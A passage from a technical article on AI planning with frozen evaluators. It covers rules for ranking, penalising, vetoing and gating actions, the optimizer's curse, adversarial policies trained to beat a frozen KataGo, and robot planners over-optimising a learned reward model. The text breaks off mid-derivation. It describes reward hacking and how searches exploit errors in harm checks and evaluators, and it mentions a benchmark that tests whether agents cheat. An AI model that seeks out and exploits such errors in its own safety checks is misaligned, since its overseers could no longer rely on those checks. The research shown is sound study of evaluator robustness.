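# Planning with a Frozen Evaluator: Ranking, Vetoing and Gating Actions Before They Are Taken

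## What it means to plan with a fixed evaluator

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing an action by first predicting where the available actions would lead. A planning agent needs a source of possible actions, a way to predict their results, and a way to score those results. In many systems the score comes from a learned function, usually a neural network trained on finished games, human judgements or records of past failures. Such a function is an *evaluator*, and it is *frozen* if nothing changes it while the agent plans and acts. Go programs, robot controllers and language-model agents all use frozen evaluators. They differ mainly in how they use the score. Some execute the action that scores best, while others refuse any action whose predicted harm is too high.

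### The planning loop

A robot arm that has to move a glass across a crowded table first proposes *candidates*, say 100 short sequences of movements. A *world model*, a learned predictor of the state that follows an action, then computes where each sequence would leave the arm and the glass. (Planning in a board game uses the exact rules instead, and laboratory studies often use a physics simulator.) The evaluator scores each of these *imagined states*, and the agent uses the scores to select one sequence or reject them all. If it selects one, it executes only the first movement, observes the table again, and makes a new plan.

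In model-predictive control, an agent plans a sequence of actions, executes only the first, and then plans again. Replanning helps because predictions get worse the further ahead they reach, and each new observation replaces an imagined state with a real one. The planner in *Flow Equivariant World Models* (2026), a preprint on predicting partly hidden scenes, is about as small as a working version gets. Its agent has four possible actions, looks three steps ahead and tries all 64 sequences. Trying every sequence is impossible when movements are continuous, so the controller in *ADAPT* (2026), a preprint on heating and cooling buildings, draws 16 random six-step sequences from a bell-shaped distribution, at first centred on the middle of the permitted range, and repeats the draw over several rounds.

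The alternative to planning is a *policy*, a function that maps the current state directly to an action, without search. Any foresight it has was learned in training, so it acts quickly, but changing its goal usually means more training. A planner can keep its world model and swap the evaluator, which is how *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) carries one agent from task to task. Planning takes much more computation, however. The planner in *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026), a preprint on simulated robots, simulates 256 candidate sequences of 20 steps before every action, which is more than 5,000 simulated steps where a policy needs one pass through its network. On a simulated two-legged runner, planning with a perfect evaluator, the true reward, earned 980 points per episode, against 412 for the policy around which the planner drew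 its candidates. The two approaches combine easily, as they did here, with a policy supplying the proposals and an evaluator ranking them.

### Value, harm and four rules for using them

The notation comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, and Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, sets it out in the usual way. A state is s, an action is a, and r is the reward of a single step. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Two value functions follow:

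- V(s) is the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, for an agent that starts in s and follows its policy.
- Q(s, a) is the same sum for an agent that takes action a first and follows its policy from then on.

Q(s, a) is the expected value of r + γV(s′), where s′ is the next state, so an agent with a world model and V can compute Q.

The definition of a harm function h(s, a) is less settled. One workable definition is the probability, from 0 to 1, that taking a in s leads to an outcome the designers want to exclude, such as a collision, so lower values are better. In practice V, Q and h are all learned estimates, and their errors cause most of the problems that come up later.

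Let C be the set of candidates. Four rules turn scores into behaviour:

- Ranking: execute the a in C with the largest Q(s, a).
- Penalty: execute the a in C with the largest Q(s, a) − λh(s, a), where λ is the price of one unit of harm.
- Veto: discard every a with h(s, a) > τ, where τ is a threshold, and execute whichever of the rest has the largest Q(s, a).
- One-step gate: take the single action a that a policy has put forward and execute it if h(s, a) ≤ τ. Otherwise execute the fallback.

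Bakshi and Bose's planner uses a softer variant of ranking. It executes a weighted average of the candidates, with weights that rise steeply with the score. A gate, unlike a veto, does not compare candidates. It can block a bad action but cannot find a better one, so its quality depends heavily on the fallback, which may be to stop, ask a person or request another proposal. Stopping is not always safe, for example when a car is on a motorway. A veto also needs a fallback for when no candidate passes.

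### One step ahead or many

An evaluator can score the next state or a longer stretch of future. For a sequence of three actions the usual score is

J = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³V(ŝ₃),

where ŝ₃ is the imagined state after the third action and the rewards are predictions as well. *ADAPT* scores its six-step sequences in this form. If V were exact, the agent could look a single step ahead and lose nothing, because V(ŝ₁) already sums up everything that comes later. Each further step of lookahead replaces part of V with predicted rewards, and so moves the burden of being right from the evaluator to the world model.

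How much a planner can rely on the world model depends on the model's accuracy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a theoretical preprint on small, finite environments, gives a formula for a safe planning horizon. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the model's probabilities for the next state are off by at most δ. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps that matter. As long as it stays below √(ε/δ), no policy can beat another by more than ε in the model and lose to it by more than ε in reality. With δ at 0.01 and ε at one unit of reward, the formula allows 10 steps; the paper's exact bound allows 11. Under this formula, a horizon ten times longer requires a model a hundred times more accurate for the same ε.

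A planner can also fail by looking too few steps ahead. Bakshi and Bose ran their 20-step planner on a simulated one-legged hopper with the true reward and exact dynamics, which ruled out errors in the evaluator and the world model. Harder search still lowered the return from 575 to 396. In most of those runs, the hopper fell over before the episode ended, and the fall lay beyond the 20 steps that the planner scored. Harm can be missed in the same way. If h covers only the next state, a driving agent on an icy road may pass the last point at which it could brake in time, because h registers no harm until the crash is unavoidable.

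### One example through all the rules

Suppose an agent has three candidate actions. A has value 10 and harm 0.6, B has value 7 and harm 0.2, and C has value 5 and harm 0.1. The harm weight λ is 10, the threshold τ is 0.5, and the policy behind the one-step gate proposes A.

| Rule | As given | A's value doubles to 20 | A's harm reads 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by value | A | A | A |
| Penalty, λ = 10 | B (A 4, B 5, C 4) | A (A 14, B 5, C 4) | A (A 9, B 5, C 4) |
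| Veto, τ = 0.5 | B | B | A |
| One-step gate, τ = 0.5 | fallback | fallback | A |

With the original values, the penalty and the veto lead to the same choice, but they lead to different choices once A becomes valuable enough. Under the penalty, A's extra 0.4 of harm lowers its score by 4 points, so A wins as soon as its value passes 11. Raising λ raises that threshold but can't remove it, because a large enough value outweighs any finite penalty. Raising λ too far also rules out B. With the original values, the agent picks B only while λ is between 7.5 and 20, and above 20 it picks C, the safest and least useful of the three.

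The veto rules out A however valuable A becomes, but it ignores differences in harm among candidates below the threshold. If there were a fourth candidate with value 7.1 and harm 0.49, a planner using the veto would choose it over B, even though it has more than twice B's harm and only 0.1 more value.

The last column matters most for what follows. It shows what happens when the agent reaches a state unlike the evaluator's training data (*out of distribution*) and the harm function returns 0.1 for A, although the true value is still 0.6. Every rule now leads to A, even the veto, because it relies on the harm function's incorrect estimate.

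Some errors do less damage. Suppose that the harm function overstates all three candidates by 0.35. The penalty scores become 0.5, 1.5 and 0.5, and B still wins, because an error common to all candidates cancels when the agent compares them. Bakshi and Bose make the general point that only differences in error between candidates can change the choice in planning. A shared error can still change which candidates pass a threshold. With the same shift, B's estimated harm is 0.55, so it fails the veto, which leaves C. If the function had understated harm instead, candidates above the true threshold could have passed together. Penalties and rankings therefore depend on getting the order right, whereas a veto or a gate also depends on the absolute level of the estimates.

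### The optimizer's curse

Even an evaluator that is right on average will overrate the candidate the agent selects. A high score can come from a good candidate or from an error in its favour, and picking the highest score favours both. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for decision analysts who rank projects by estimated value and then find that the chosen ones disappoint.

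Let b be the option with the highest true value and c the selected option, which has the highest score. Since c scores at least as high as b and its true value is no higher, the score of c exceeds its true value by at least as much as the score of b exceeds its own. The excess for b averages zero, because b is fixed before any errors occur and the scores are unbiased. The excess for c therefore averages at least zero.

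Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduces the original calculations of how far the winner's score exceeds its true value. If every option is worth exactly zero and the scoring errors have a standard deviation of 1, the winner scores 0.85 on average with three options and 1.54 with ten. The gap shrinks when the options really differ, since the best one then tends to win on merit, but it shrinks less than the original paper claimed. In a *Correction to* the paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) reported a mistake in their simulation. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the expected gap is 0.54, not 0.22.

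A planner usually has a moderately good evaluator and candidates that differ in quality. For this case, the preprint *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives a formula. With the average candidate's value set to zero, the winner's average true value is the average top score multiplied by the evaluator's reliability, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in quality. If each score is the sum of a true value and an error, and the two are independent standard normal variables, then scores have a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41, and the reliability is one half. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.51, so the best-scored of 100 candidates scores about 2.51 × 1.41, or 3.5, on average, and its true value averages half that, about 1.8.

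A random candidate would be worth 0 and the truly best one about 2.5, so selecting with an evaluator that is half noise still recovers most of the available value. In this simple model, adding candidates never makes the outcome worse, but it does widen the gap between the chosen candidate's score and its true value. *Over-optimisation*, in which the score keeps rising while the true outcome falls, can occur when some candidates are unfamiliar. Suppose that 50 candidates resemble the training data, with an error spread of 1, and 50 do not, with an error spread of 3. The best-scoring familiar candidate scores about 3.2 and is worth about 1.6. The best-scoring unfamiliar one scores about 7.1 and is worth about 0.7. The agent nearly always picks the unfamiliar one, and so does worse than it would have with only the 50 familiar candidates.

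The number of candidates matters less than this spread. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), another preprint, states that if no candidate's error has heavier tails than a normal variable with standard deviation σ, the best-scored of K candidates is overrated by at most σ√(2 ln K) on average. When σ is 1, this limit is 3.0 for 100 candidates and 4.3 for 10,000, but tripling σ triples the limit.

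Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as a noisy reading and pull it towards a prior estimate, more strongly the noisier it is. In the mixed example, this would cut the unfamiliar score from 7.1 to 0.7 and the familiar one from 3.2 to 1.6, and the agent would choose correctly. When all candidates are equally uncertain, the correction shrinks every score by the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged. But Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities should come from. To discount a score, the agent has to know that the candidate is unfamiliar and how unreliable that makes the score.

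Hu and Tang also measured the effect by letting language models rewrite their own instructions and keep any version that scored better on a small set of test questions. With 16 questions, the final score overstated accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 questions, it overstated accuracy by 1 to 5 points. *Holdout Best-of-N* (2026) explains that when the judge's scores vary randomly, fresh scores for the winner remove the selection noise. But a deterministic evaluator repeats its error when it scores the same input again, so only a different evaluator or a real outcome can expose the error.

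Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) note in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* that an optimiser can exploit a model's errors even when the model fits its training data very well. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme case in which a treatment is chosen using an accurate, well-calibrated model, but none of its predicted benefit is real. The model's errors occur where data are sparse and hardly affect its average accuracy, but the optimiser's choices fall in exactly that region.

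The optimizer's curse also applies to harm, but in the opposite direction. An agent that searches for high value among candidates below a harm threshold will tend to find the ones whose harm the evaluator has underestimated.

### Where the errors come from

When a plan turns out worse than its score, the fault can lie with the evaluator or with the world model, and selection magnifies either. Return to the arm and the glass. The world model may correctly predict that the glass will lie broken on the floor, while the evaluator, which has never seen broken glass, scores that scene as harmless. Or the evaluator may be sound and the world model wrong: it predicts an upright glass, the evaluator rightly approves of upright glasses, and the glass falls. An identity separates the two. Write V̂ for the learned evaluator, V for the true value, s′ for the state that really follows and ŝ for the imagined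 one. Then

V̂(ŝ) − V(s′) = [V̂(s′) − V(s′)] + [V̂(ŝ) − V̂(s′)].

The first bracket is the evaluator's error on a real state. The second is the change in score caused by the world model predicting a state that will not occur. Both may average zero for a candidate picked at random, but they generally do not for the highest-scoring candidate out of 100, because choosing the highest score tends to favour sequences whose combined errors raise it.

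Researchers can isolate each part. Bakshi and Bose ran most of their tests on the true simulator, which makes the second bracket zero, so any bad scores in those tests came from the evaluator. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) isolated the other part in *CriticJEPA*, a preprint on visual navigation and manipulation. They executed competing plans from identical saved states and compared the predicted distance to the goal with the distance reached, using the same frozen network to measure both. The same world model ranked some sets of plans informatively and others no better than chance, so its reliability depended partly on how the plans had been generated.

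The diagnosis is harder outside such experiments. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines *model exploitation* as a case where one policy scores higher than another under the learned world model but lower in the real world. *Reward hacking* is the same reversal caused by a wrong reward function. The paper proves that for every reversal caused by a wrong world model, some wrong reward function would produce the same reversal in the real world. Therefore, if an agent ranks the worse of two policies higher, that alone does not show whether to repair the world model or the reward function.

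A better world model is not enough to guarantee good planning. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that model accuracy did not fully explain why search hurt one learning agent's performance. The paper attributes the harm to a mismatch in training, in which the value function learned from actions the planner chose, but the training procedure queried it on actions from a separate policy, which it overvalued.

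### What freezing buys and what it costs

A frozen evaluator always gives the same state the same score, so engineers can test it before deployment and know that they are deploying what they tested, although the results apply only to states like those in the test. Freezing also prevents the evaluator from drifting. If it kept learning from the reward the agent collects, it would gradually become a predictor of that reward, whatever it measured at first. A harm function built on human judgements could stop reflecting those judgements in this way. According to some proposals for general agents, fixing the evaluator also removes a motive to tamper with it.

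Experience does not correct a fixed evaluator's scores. Re-planning after every step updates the agent's estimate of its current state, but not the function that scores that estimate. If the harm function wrongly scores A at only 0.1 in an unfamiliar state, the agent will take A, cause the harm, and get the same score the next time. Of the remedies that Bakshi and Bose tried, collecting new human judgements on the planner's own trajectories helped most. This means retraining the evaluator on the states that the agent reached by planning with the old one.

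## Go programs: a fixed value network with exact rules

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines. A program can compute the exact result of every move from the rules, so any planning error must come from its learned networks or from its search, which can examine only a tiny fraction of the possible games.

In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an opponent's group by filling its last liberty. At the end, the player who controls more of the board wins.

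*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, a program that learned by self-play from random network parameters. In Go, it overtook AlphaGo Lee, the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, after eight hours of training. KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu, follows the same design. Its network has a policy output, which gives each possible move a probability, and a value output, which estimates the chance of winning from a position. Training adjusts the policy to match the search's move choices and the value output to predict who won the self-play games. Both are frozen during a match, where the policy proposes moves and the value output is the evaluator.

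### How the tree search works

AlphaZero and KataGo use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of imagined positions with the current position as its root. The search consists of many playouts, and each playout has four steps:

1. Selection: starting at the root, the program follows the move with the best PUCT score (defined below) at each position, until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
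2. Expansion: it adds that position to the tree.
3. Evaluation: the value network scores the new position. If the game is over there, the rules supply the real result instead.
4. Backup: the program includes the new score in the running average of every position on the path back to the root.

For a move that leads from position x to position c, the PUCT score is

V̄(c) + α · P(c) · √n(x) / (1 + n(c)).

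V̄(c) is the average score of c and all the positions examined below it. P(c) is the policy's probability for the move, n(c) is the number of playouts through c, n(x) is the total for all moves from x, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have scored well so far. The second favours moves to which the policy gives a high probability and which the search has seldom tried. On the opponent's turn, the program subtracts the second term and follows the lowest score, since the opponent wants the opposite result.

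After a fixed number of playouts, the program normally plays the most visited move, though some settings choose at random, with more visits making a move more likely. The number of playouts per move, usually given as "visits", measures how much the program searches. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that the policy output limits the breadth of the tree and the value output limits its depth. The search can stop at an unfinished position because the value network scores it, and any error in that score enters the averages.

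### One overrated position

Suppose a program can play A or B, and its policy gives each move a probability of 0.5. Every position after A has a true winning chance of 0.6, and every position after B has 0.4. Let α be 1, and suppose the search has tried each move once. With a correct value network, A's PUCT score is 0.6 + 0.5 × √2 / 2, or 0.95, and B's is 0.75, so the third playout goes to A. After ten playouts, A has seven visits and B has three, and the program plays A.

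Now suppose the value network scores the position immediately after B at 0.9 instead of 0.4, and scores everything else correctly. B's PUCT score rises to 1.25, so the third playout goes to B. After five playouts B leads by three visits to two, and a program that stopped there would play the worse move. But every playout through B after the first returns a correct 0.4, so B's average drops from 0.9 to 0.65, then 0.57, then 0.53. By the tenth playout A is ahead again.

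| Positions that the network overrates | Visits after 5 playouts | Visits after 10 playouts |
|---|---|---|
| None | A 3, B 2 | A 7, B 3 |
| Only the position right after B | A 2, B 3 | A 6, B 4 |
| Every position searched after B | A 1, B 4 | A 3, B 7 |

In the last row, the network scores every position the search reaches after B at 0.9, so extra playouts only increase B's lead. Searching longer helps if it reaches positions the network scores correctly, such as the board after a group has been lost.

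A low policy probability can delay the search in finding a refutation. Suppose a refuting move has a policy probability of 1% and the search provisionally assumes it is 0.3 worse than the main move. With α at 1, the search first tries it after about 1,100 visits to that position. At a probability of 0.1%, it takes about 92,000 visits. A refutation that consists of several such moves in a row can take much longer to find.

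### An attacker trained against a frozen KataGo

In 2022 KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves in those games. It also used tree search, but chose KataGo's moves in the tree by querying KataGo's policy network. It had no access to that network's weights. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and ended against the strongest one, with up to 131,072 visits per move.

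The first attacker found a crude exploit: it induced KataGo, playing without search, to pass when passing lost the game under the scoring rules in use. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's value network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move, but KataGo won only three. A hand-written rule against early passing stopped the exploit completely. The researchers then trained a new attacker against the patched program, and it found a much more durable weakness.

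The new attacker first places a small group that looks lost. KataGo surrounds the group with a closed ring of stones, which the attacker then gradually surrounds and captures. A beginner could usually save the ring, for instance by capturing the small group inside, but KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the estimate can stay this high for many moves after the game is irreversibly lost.

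Wu hypothesises that information travels around the ring inside the network, which then counts the same liberties several times and rates the group as very safe. To test the ring's role, Wang and colleagues broke it by changing the colour of one stone or two neighbouring stones. The score, the best moves and the safety of the groups barely changed, but many KataGo networks evaluated the position very differently. No search was involved, so the error is in the network itself. Rings are rare in normal Go, so self-play had produced few examples to learn from.

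Against KataGo without the passing rule, the attacker had these results:

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman beyond 128 visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The attacker was weak at Go in general. It ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's level, on a public server, and lost to one of the researchers, who was a novice.

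Another team member, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine, studied the attacker's games and then used the method without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the KGS server, and also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. He beat KataGo and the separately developed Leela Zero, each using 100,000 visits. The error therefore did not depend on an exact sequence of moves or on one set of network weights.

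### How far deeper search repaired the error

The falling win rates alone do not show that search corrected the evaluation, because the attacker modelled KataGo as a player without search, and its predictions became less accurate as KataGo searched more. To test KataGo's judgement directly, Pelrine picked ten positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits, each the last point at which it could have won. KataGo ranked a winning move first in two of the ten with 5,000 visits and in eight with 500,000.

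However, an attacker trained against deeper search set traps that KataGo had to see further ahead. In 25 games that KataGo lost in the low-search setting, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win. In 25 games that it lost with ten million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. KataGo also searched five positions from games it had lost with one million visits, this time using a billion visits per position, and still chose a losing move in all five. Because these positions all come from lost games, they show how persistent the error can be, but not how often search fails to fix it.

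A reader's comment on FAR.AI's later summary of this research, *Beyond the Board* (2024), suggests that low network scores may keep the search away from the line that leads to disaster. That would fit how PUCT divides its playouts, but the experiments do not separate this effect from that of overrated positions further down the tree.

### Defences since 2022

In December 2022 Wu began initializing 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with cyclic groups. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 400 games against the new network at 1,600 visits. After further training against the improved networks, the attacker won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

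*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence on later networks, along with two others. One was iterated training, in which KataGo and an attacker improved in turn for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the latest attacker and the rest were self-play. The other defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network builds up its judgement from small neighbourhoods of the board, while a vision transformer can relate distant points directly. Wu had suggested that the convolutional design might be causing the vulnerability.

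| Defended network | Attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, as share of defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
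| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, last attacker in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones. It could normally recapture, but here a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the move, so a dead group of the attacker's comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks moves illegal under this rule.

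Known attacks were easy to train against. After Wu added positions from the gift attack and the newer cyclic attack to KataGo's training, the gift attack's win rate fell from 91% to 0% and the cyclic attack's from 65% to 3%, each at the search level where it had done best in the table. But retraining an older attacker for 293 GPU-days then produced the one that beat the May 2024 network. To a human player, the cyclic attacks differ only slightly, in the size of the ring or the stones inside it, but what KataGo learned from one variant did not reliably carry over to the next.

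The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the table stalled at a 4% win rate against 4,096 visits. *Adversarial policies in Go* shows Pelrine using one of the later attacks to beat the December 2023 network playing at one visit. It adds that the attack requires more precision at higher visit counts and is difficult for people to learn.

The 467% figure for the vision transformer is high partly because it includes the training of the original attacker, from which the new attacker started, and partly because the transformer had received little training by KataGo's standards. The additional training for the attack used less compute than the transformer's own training. The original attacker, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. The weakness therefore does not require convolution, although Tseng and colleagues leave open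 whether a much deeper transformer would avoid it. They regard self-play as a likely cause, because a program whose only opponent shares its strengths and habits is unlikely to explore positions that both misjudge. KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, points out that the attack on the transformer and the separately trained attack on the nine-round network both still target cyclic groups.

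No published defence is known to have withstood a freshly trained attacker. Tseng and colleagues mention ResTNet, a 2024 hybrid of convolutional and transformer layers, which handled a set of cyclic positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but remained vulnerable. They did not attack the larger KataGo networks that appeared from May 2024, so it is not known whether those networks would resist. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still cites the original attack's win rate of more than 97%. *CheatBench* (September 2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents cheat, uses KataGo as an opponent, with a network of the same design as those of December 2023 and May 2024. Repeated engine searches confirmed its 20 Go positions, but the benchmark treats this as validation by finite search, not as proof that only one play wins.

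### What the attacks imply for a planner without an opponent

The attacker's 97% win rate does not measure how often KataGo fails in ordinary play, let alone how often another kind of planner would. The attacker needed about a million games and unlimited queries to a copy of KataGo. People had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting the weakness. A heating controller or a robot arm usually has no adversary steering it towards its evaluator's worst errors.

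The network misjudged the ring positions even when nobody was playing, so the attacker did not create the error. Wang and colleagues also describe a position in which Black can always win by connecting its groups whenever White threatens to separate them. When KataGo played both sides, it lost as Black 40% of the time. This test had no hostile opponent, but a person had designed the position, and it looks nothing like normal Go.

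Ladders are better evidence that an evaluator's errors can survive a search with exact rules when nobody is looking for them. A ladder is a basic tactic in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board. Ladders are common in ordinary games, yet Go programs can misjudge whether the group will escape even with thousands of playouts. Wu dealt with this by giving KataGo's network the output of a hand-written ladder detector. Programs with this fault were still very strong, so such errors need not ruin a planner's average performance.

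The damage an error does also depends on which states the agent reaches. Midway through training, an early version of the attack became less successful against one of KataGo's weakest networks while beating stronger ones. The researchers think the weak network also misjudged the danger, but made so many routine defensive moves that it often saved its group by accident. Similarly, a planner whose proposals stay close to familiar behaviour may never encounter its evaluator's worst errors. New proposals could expose those errors even if the evaluator stays the same.

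Without an opponent, a planner that maximises its evaluator's score can be led to overrated states, as the optimizer's curse predicts and experiments with learned world models show. Go's tree search partly guards against this because at every second move it searches for the reply that is worst for the program, which can expose a plan that scores well by mistake. A planner acting alone maximises the score at every step without this check, so it may be more exposed to overrated states than KataGo is in an ordinary game.

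A planner without an adversary is less likely to run into the evaluator's errors than KataGo was when it played the trained attacker. The attacker learned from real wins and losses, so its training favoured positions where KataGo's score was high but the true outcome was bad. A planner selects only for high scores, and many high-scoring states are good. The Go experiments show that a very strong evaluator can have such errors and that they can persist despite very large amounts of search. To measure how often a planner reaches them on its own, one would have to run it without an adversary and compare its predicted scores with the actual outcomes.

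## Robot control against a reward model learned from human preferences

Bakshi and Bose measured how much an evaluator's errors hurt the performance of simulated robots that plan without an opponent. The robots plan using a reward model trained on comparisons of short clips. The planner predicts outcomes with the true simulator, so any ranking errors come from the reward model. The simulator also computes the true return, which is the total reward from an episode, but the planner has no access to it.

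### Learning a reward from comparisons

People find it hard to put a number on a robot's movement, but they can usually tell which of two clips looks better. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, turns such choices into a reward function. A network gives each step of a clip a reward, and R̂ is the sum over the clip. The model then assumes that a person prefers clip A to clip B with probability

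1 / (1 + exp(−(R̂(A) − R̂(B)))).

If the two clips have equal sums, each has a 50% probability of being chosen. A clip that leads by one point has a 73% probability, and a clip that leads by two points has an 88% probability. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. An answer of "can't tell" counts as half a vote for each clip.

Bakshi and Bose used preference labels from three sources. For two simulated walkers, they used 2,000 crowd-sourced comparisons each, which matched the true ranking on 73% of pairs for HalfCheetah and 64% for Hopper. For a simulated arm that opens a drawer, slides a plate or opens a window, a program supplied the labels, with random mistakes that left 86–88% correct. Bakshi and Bose also compared clips themselves, without seeing the true returns. On the drawer task, each judged 300 pairs and agreed with the true ranking on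 nearly 98% of the pairs they could decide.

### How the planner searches

The planner uses Model Predictive Path Integral control, or MPPI, a form of model-predictive control that averages many random plans. At every time step it does the following:

1. A policy trained to imitate recorded behaviour, called the cloned policy, produces a 20-step plan from the current state.
2. The planner makes 256 copies of this plan and adds random noise to every action.
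3. The simulator runs each copy, and the reward model adds up the predicted rewards to give a score Ĵ.
4. The planner gives each copy a weight proportional to exp(Ĵ/λ), averages the copies with these weights, and executes the first action of the average.

A lower temperature λ makes the search stronger. If three plans score 2, 1 and 0, their weights at λ = 3 are 45%, 32% and 23%, so the result is close to a plain average. At λ = 1 the best plan gets 67% of the weight, and at λ = 0.01 it gets practically all of it. Bakshi and Bose call λ = 3 gentle search and λ = 0.01 hard search. At a very large λ, all weights are equal and the reward model has no influence. In that case the robot executes the average of the noisy copies, which usually does somewhat worse than the cloned policy.

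### What harder search did

The table gives the average true return over 10 or 20 runs.

| Task and labels | Cloned policy, no planning | Learned reward, gentle search | Learned reward, hard search | True reward, hard search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
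| Drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

Harder search lowered the true return in all five cases. On HalfCheetah, gentle search against the learned reward beat the cloned policy. On the drawer and the plate, even gentle search was worse than not planning. Hopper is a poor test of the reward model because 20 steps of lookahead miss its falls, and hard search did badly there even with the true reward.

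The drawer task with human labels had the worst outcome. The planner opened the drawer in all 20 runs with gentle search, but in none at any temperature of 0.1 or below. In one recorded run, the hand made its pulling movement about 10 centimetres in front of the handle. With synthetic labels, the arm instead parked in a corner of the workspace that the reward model scored highly but the labelled data had never covered.

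Search against a learned reward sometimes helps. On the window task, hard search raised the return from 295 to between 375 and 392, regardless of the number of labels. Human labels also sometimes work better than synthetic ones. On the plate task, hard search scored 1,066 with one author's 300 labels and 499 with synthetic labels on the same pairs.

The losses did not depend on having an exact simulator or on the form of the reward model's input. When Bakshi and Bose replaced the simulator with a learned world model, which adds errors of its own, harder search still cut the drawer return from 842 to 650. The planner exploited a reward model that judged camera images even more heavily, opening the drawer in only one of ten runs.

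### Why held-out accuracy gave no warning

The usual check on a reward model is to hold back some labelled pairs and count how many it orders correctly. The drawer model trained on 500 labels scored 0.88, and the model trained on human labels scored 0.97, the highest of any model.

Bakshi and Bose then tested the models on the choices a planner faces. They took the 256 proposals at each state along the cloned policy's episodes and correlated the learned scores with the true returns. The correlation for the 500-label drawer model was 0.07. If both quantities are roughly normal, the model orders 52% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by chance.

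The two tests differ in difficulty. The labelled clips came from episodes whose action noise ranged from none to heavy, so many pairs contain one plainly better clip. The planner's proposals all start in the same state and are noisy copies of the same plan, so they differ only slightly. A reward model can learn to distinguish competence from flailing and still be unable to rank 256 competent attempts. On Hopper, however, the learned reward did better on the proposals. Its correlation with the true reward was 0.66 across them, but only 0.08 across single steps of the labelled data.

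Follow-up tests on the human labels support this reading. The person had answered "can't tell" on 55 of the 300 drawer pairs. When Bakshi and Bose replaced all the labels with the true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, and dropping 55 random pairs gave the same result. When they dropped the 55 "can't tell" pairs instead, leaving 245 in their true order, it never opened the drawer. The missing information was in the close pairs, which a person finds hardest to judge and which held-out accuracy on decided pairs doesn't measure.

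The correlation on proposals still captures only some of what can go wrong. It describes the states that the cloned policy visits, but hard search takes the robot to other states. In nearly all the tasks where search made performance worse, the model ranked proposals even less accurately in those other states. In the plate task, the selected plans were on balance better than the average proposal over their 20 steps, and the loss came from what happened afterwards.

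### How far a score can mislead

How much true improvement can a planner count on when it knows only the typical size of the scoring errors? Let there be N proposals with true returns Jᵢ, scores Ĵᵢ and errors eᵢ = Ĵᵢ − Jᵢ. The planner gives proposal i a weight wᵢ, scaled so that the weights average 1. Equal weights mean no search. Compared with no search, the predicted gain is the average of (wᵢ − 1)Ĵᵢ, and the true gain is the average of (wᵢ − 1)Jᵢ. Subtracting one from the other leaves

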